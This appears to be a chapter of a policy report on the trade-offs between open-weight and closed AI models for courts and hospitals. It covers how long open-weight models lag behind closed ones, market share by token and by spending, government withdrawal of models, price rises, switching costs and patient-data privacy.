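Test scores and prices describe a model on the day they were recorded. A court or hospital that plans to use a model for years also needs to know how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones, what would happen if its provider withdrew the model or raised the price, and whether it may send its documents to that provider.

### How many days open-weight models are behind

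Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general score that puts older and newer models on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had at least the same score, and counts the days since then.

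On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 93 days behind. The best open-weight model from an American company, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any model, 368.

The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175, so the lag at release shows no steady trend.

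The measure also ignores how many points separate the models. Suppose the best closed model scores 320 until 1 September, when a new one scores 368. An open-weight model that scores 321 on 1 October is 30 days behind by this measure, although it is 47 points below the leader. A large jump by a closed company can therefore make the lag look short. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

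Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. On Epoch's own index, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag at around three months. Both estimates are rough because the index scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8), so the intervals overlap.

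The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months for computer security and about seven months for judging photographs of half-assembled furniture. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on computer security, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

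Mozilla collected two results that are closer to legal and medical work. In one test, models had to find several facts hidden in a million-token text. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 41%, a gap that matters to a lawyer with a very large case file. In the other, which compares models on professional tasks, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, so graders would be expected to prefer Claude Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

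None of these figures measures performance on specialist text in many languages. In the 30-language game test, open-weight models trailed closed models by much more in Irish than in English, so a lag of three months on a general index could be much longer in a small language. Users can find out how large the lag is only by testing both kinds of model in that language.

### What people use

Until recently, most users chose closed models, even though open-weight models seem to be only a few months behind. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied daily token counts from the OpenRouter marketplace from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Open models cost about a sixth as much per token and scored on average 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

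Nagle and Yue then estimated how much money users could save by switching:

1. They looked for users who had chosen a closed model although an open one scored higher and cost less.
2. They moved this use to the better open model, which would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57% to 80% of what customers spent there.
3. They assumed that the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion, could save a similar share. At about 70%, this gives $24.8 billion a year.

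With other estimates of the size of the market, the saving ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The weakest step is the extrapolation, because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that its users are keener than most to try open models, so the saving elsewhere is probably larger. This may be true, but the calculation also treats a model as better if it scores higher on general tests and has a lower price per token. Yet GLM-5.2 nearly matched GPT-5.4 on GPQA but was far behind it on the games in English. Some users who seem to waste money may therefore have tested the open model on their own work and found it worse. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they cannot see why users chose a model. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects.

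Use changed quickly after their study. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz, found that open-weight models were processing about a third of tokens by late 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy paper, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 23% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of July 2026.

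Comparing this 23% with the earlier 80% exaggerates the change, because the 23% leaves out closed models from other companies, such as Alibaba. By Taboga's own measure, the four companies' share was 62% in January 2026. Their traffic kept growing, from 4.6 trillion tokens a week in January to 13.2 trillion in July. Open-weight models gained share mostly by taking more of the new traffic.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts the open-weight share at 78% in the week of 23 November. Vercel, an American company that hosts websites, runs a similar gateway for software developers. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models passed half of its tokens in August. The table puts the figures together:

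| Source | Gateway | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter | OpenRouter | Week of 1 December 2025 | 31% | not given |
| OpenRouter | OpenRouter | Week of 23 November 2026 | 78% | just over a quarter |
| Vercel | Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel | Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |
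| Kitson | Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

Closed models still account for most of the spending on both gateways. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculates from Vercel's August figures that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model. Anthropic alone received 64% of the spending.

Token shares are also a poor measure of how many people use a model or what they use it for. Much of the growth comes from agents, programs that call a model many times to complete one task and send the whole history again at each step. In October 2026, the average agent request on OpenRouter had about 86,200 tokens, against 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, agents accounted for 79% of the tokens but only 21% of the requests. A few developers who move their agents to a cheap model can therefore shift the total more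 than thousands of people who ask single questions.

### Whom the gateways leave out

Gateways attract developers who want to switch easily between models. Gateway data omit many of the users who matter most for specialist text. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers sends nothing through a gateway, and a law firm worried about security may contract directly with a closed provider. Nagle and Yue also exclude chat subscriptions and models that customers have fine-tuned.

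OpenRouter's data leave out a large amount of traffic. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in November Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customised models alone. This exceeds OpenRouter's total of about 250 trillion tokens a week, or 36 trillion a day. Lambert calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and has not seen large cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, separate open from closed use.

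Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 29% of the tokens in Vercel's figures in June 2026, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was using one in production.

The published shares do not separate legal or medical work, or one language from another. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of any request. OpenRouter sorted about 0.25% of requests by topic with an automatic classifier that reads at most the first 1,000 characters, and the researchers located users by their billing address. Usage on the gateways shows that developers find open-weight models good enough for a great deal of work, but it cannot show whether those models are good enough for legal work in a Maltese court.

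### When a government withdraws a model

Customers can suddenly lose access to a closed model for reasons unrelated to them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, also notes that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The official framework for checking new models is voluntary, but the analysis argues that it works as a licensing system in practice.

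A customer who could switch to an older Claude model or another provider would have lost some quality for 19 days. A court that had approved only one of the two models would have had to stop using AI for that work or quickly approve a replacement. Organisations outside the United States also have little influence on American export decisions.

Open weights protect best against withdrawal when an organisation has already downloaded the model, because it keeps its copy whatever happens to the developer. Customers of a hosted open model have less protection, because the host can also shut down or be ordered to withdraw the model, but they can usually move to another host with the same weights. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

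Relying on the developer's own service is a risk with open models too. Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions a few days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it did not have enough computers to meet demand.

Governments can also restrict the use of open-weight models. Australia banned DeepSeek products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction for its administration that July. A bill in the US Congress would bar federal agencies from using AI from countries such as China, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. Taboga argues that such rules should distinguish a Chinese company's online service from a copy of its model on a trusted local server, because the local copy sends nothing to the developer. A public body that relies on a Chinese open-weight model still risks a ban that does not make this distinction.

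### Retired models and results that nobody can repeat

Companies also retire closed models for ordinary business reasons. In March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its early model for writing computer code, that it would end access three days later. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's Policies Hinder Reproducible Research on Language Models* that this would make many published studies impossible to repeat. OpenAI then let researchers apply to keep using the model.

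Providers now usually give longer notice and sell dated versions, such as the GPT-4o of 20 November 2024, which do not change while on sale but can still be retired. Several results on legal text depend on GPT-4o, including the privacy-policy audit, the Swiss translation scores and one of the three judges in LEXam. If OpenAI stopped offering it, nobody could reproduce the Swiss translation scores exactly, though Fan and colleagues could still rerun LEXam's two open-weight judges.

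Repeatability is also useful outside research. If a person challenges a decision and asks how the system reached it, a court that has kept the same weights, prompt and software can run the case again. The court must also have recorded the settings and not have switched to a compressed version of the model, which may answer differently.

An organisation that keeps using an old model falls further behind newer ones. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models when Meta released it in July 2024. By the same count, a laboratory still using it on 3 December 2026 would be more than 900 days behind. An organisation can reduce this problem by keeping an old model to repeat past results and testing newer ones for new work.

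### Price rises and the cost of switching

Closed providers often raise prices by launching a more expensive model instead of charging more for the old one. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers can keep using the old model until the provider retires it.

Prices for open-weight models can rise too. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price rise for an open model. The rise would have a fairly small effect on users who submit long documents and receive short answers, because input makes up most of their bill. Users could also move to a cheaper host of the same model, which limits how far a developer can raise its price. OpenAI and Anthropic do not face this competition for their closed models.

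Moving from one model to another still takes work, and Taboga lists what is involved: connections to other software, access permissions, saved conversations, and prompts and tests written for a particular model. An organisation that handles specialist text also has to refine its prompts and recheck its error rate.

This can keep users with one company. Among Vercel's customers, nine out of ten teams using Claude Fable 5 cut back in August, and more of them moved to the cheaper Claude Opus 5 than to any other model. But a large enough saving can persuade a company to switch providers. Taboga reports that Lindy, an American startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

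Switching from a closed model to an open one takes work, as does switching back. An organisation can limit this work by storing its prompts, test documents and expert labels separately from any provider's system. It can then test a new model in days.

### Records that may not leave the hospital

Privacy rules can restrict the choice of language model. Staff in German hospitals read patient records and enter details of each tumour into a database, mostly by hand, and these rules make it difficult to send the records to an outside company. In *Can Open Source Large Language Models Be Used for Tumor Documentation in Germany?*, Lenz, Ustjanzew and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that a hospital can run itself could help.

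In one study, eleven open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters had to identify tumour diagnoses in anonymised excerpts from urologists' notes, assign the right code from the International Classification of Diseases, and find the date of the first diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Mistral NeMo 12B did about equally well. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did clearly worse, and larger ones did no better.

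A hospital could therefore use a model small enough for a single graphics processor, as in the larger study of Dutch, English and Czech medical reports. The German study included no closed model, so it does not measure how much accuracy a hospital loses by keeping its records in-house. If the law forbids sending the records out, that loss matters less than whether the local model is accurate enough for the job.

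Using an outside service puts private data at risk. Taboga cites a 2026 case in which an earlier version of Kimi disclosed a user's CV to an unrelated person. Chinese law also requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. A hospital avoids both problems by running the weights on a machine with no outside connection, but must then secure that machine itself.

Closed models can sometimes be used for confidential text. According to Mozilla, closed providers' standard offerings include independent security reports, compliance with American health-privacy rules and agreements not to store customers' data. Taboga adds that banks, hospitals and lawyers often need a supplier they can hold legally responsible, which they do not get by downloading a model. A small clinic with no security staff might protect its patients' data better with a good contract than with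 a poorly maintained server.

### What open models depend on

Self-hosting replaces dependence on a provider with dependence on hardware and staff. Taboga notes that a user needs graphics processors, machine-learning staff, and ways to test and monitor the model. He concludes that the organisations able to turn published weights into a working service are an important but small part of the market.

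In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, more developers used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half used both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Asked about obstacles, 27% named the cost of hardware, 26% security or compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% difficult deployment. Only 17% said that the models were not good enough.

Mozilla concludes that open models lack tools rather than ability. It campaigns for open-source AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, although it also publishes results that favour closed models. The survey covers developers in general, so it does not show that open models are good enough for specialist work in small languages. In Western Europe, more respondents named maintenance and deployment (27% each) than hardware costs (25%), which suggests that a European court would need to budget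 for staff as well as equipment.

The leading open-weight models also come from a few companies. According to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenRouter's study, seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers are in China, and those seven account for 83% of the open-weight tokens. An organisation that is not allowed to use Chinese models therefore has fewer models to choose from and lags further behind the closed ones. By Raschka's measure, it would be about six months behind with Amazon Ergo, instead of three with Kimi.

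Companies that release model weights are not obliged to keep doing so. Epoch's table lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark, both from spring 2026, as available only through an API, although Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama were among the best-known open-weight families. Llama users kept the versions they already had. Other companies have moved the opposite way. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-OSS in 2025 after years of keeping its main language models closed.

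Companies release model weights partly because it helps their other business. Taboga compares this with the software industry, where Microsoft came to sell and support the free Linux system on its cloud service. A company that earns money from cloud computing or chips, such as Amazon or Nvidia, can afford to give a model away. A company that depends on selling its model has more reason to stop releasing the weights.

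In some small languages, such as Irish and Wolof, avoiding dependence on closed providers may mean accepting a much worse model. A public body that needs a model to converse in Irish could use a closed one now and keep its test set, so that it can tell when an open-weight model is good enough to switch to. If the documents are confidential, it may be better to leave the work to people for now.

### Public and national models

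Governments can reduce dependence on foreign companies by paying for their own models. The clearest example is Apertus, which a Swiss consortium trained on public supercomputers. A Swiss court could keep using it if every foreign provider left the market. Its training data is also published, so researchers can check whether it contains the documents used in a test.

Apertus is much less accurate than the best alternatives, as its low scores on the Swiss law exams showed. One project's results do not show that public models must be weak, and the game test left out three models with EU funding. Companies such as Moonshot and Amazon may have spent far more on training. But a government that wanted a legal assistant today would get better answers from another developer's open-weight model on a public server. The government would still control the documents and could keep the weights, but it could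 not inspect the training data.

Public money may achieve more when spent on work that companies have little reason to do. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. For legal text, the equivalent would be a collection of documents originally written in Maltese or Estonian and labelled by local lawyers. Small models trained on labelled examples did very well in several of the classification tests, and a court could also use the collection to test any new model, open or closed.

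Courts could also share a server. A single court is unlikely to have enough documents to make a rented machine cheaper than a closed model, but a national service for all courts might have enough, and it would need only one team to maintain the system.
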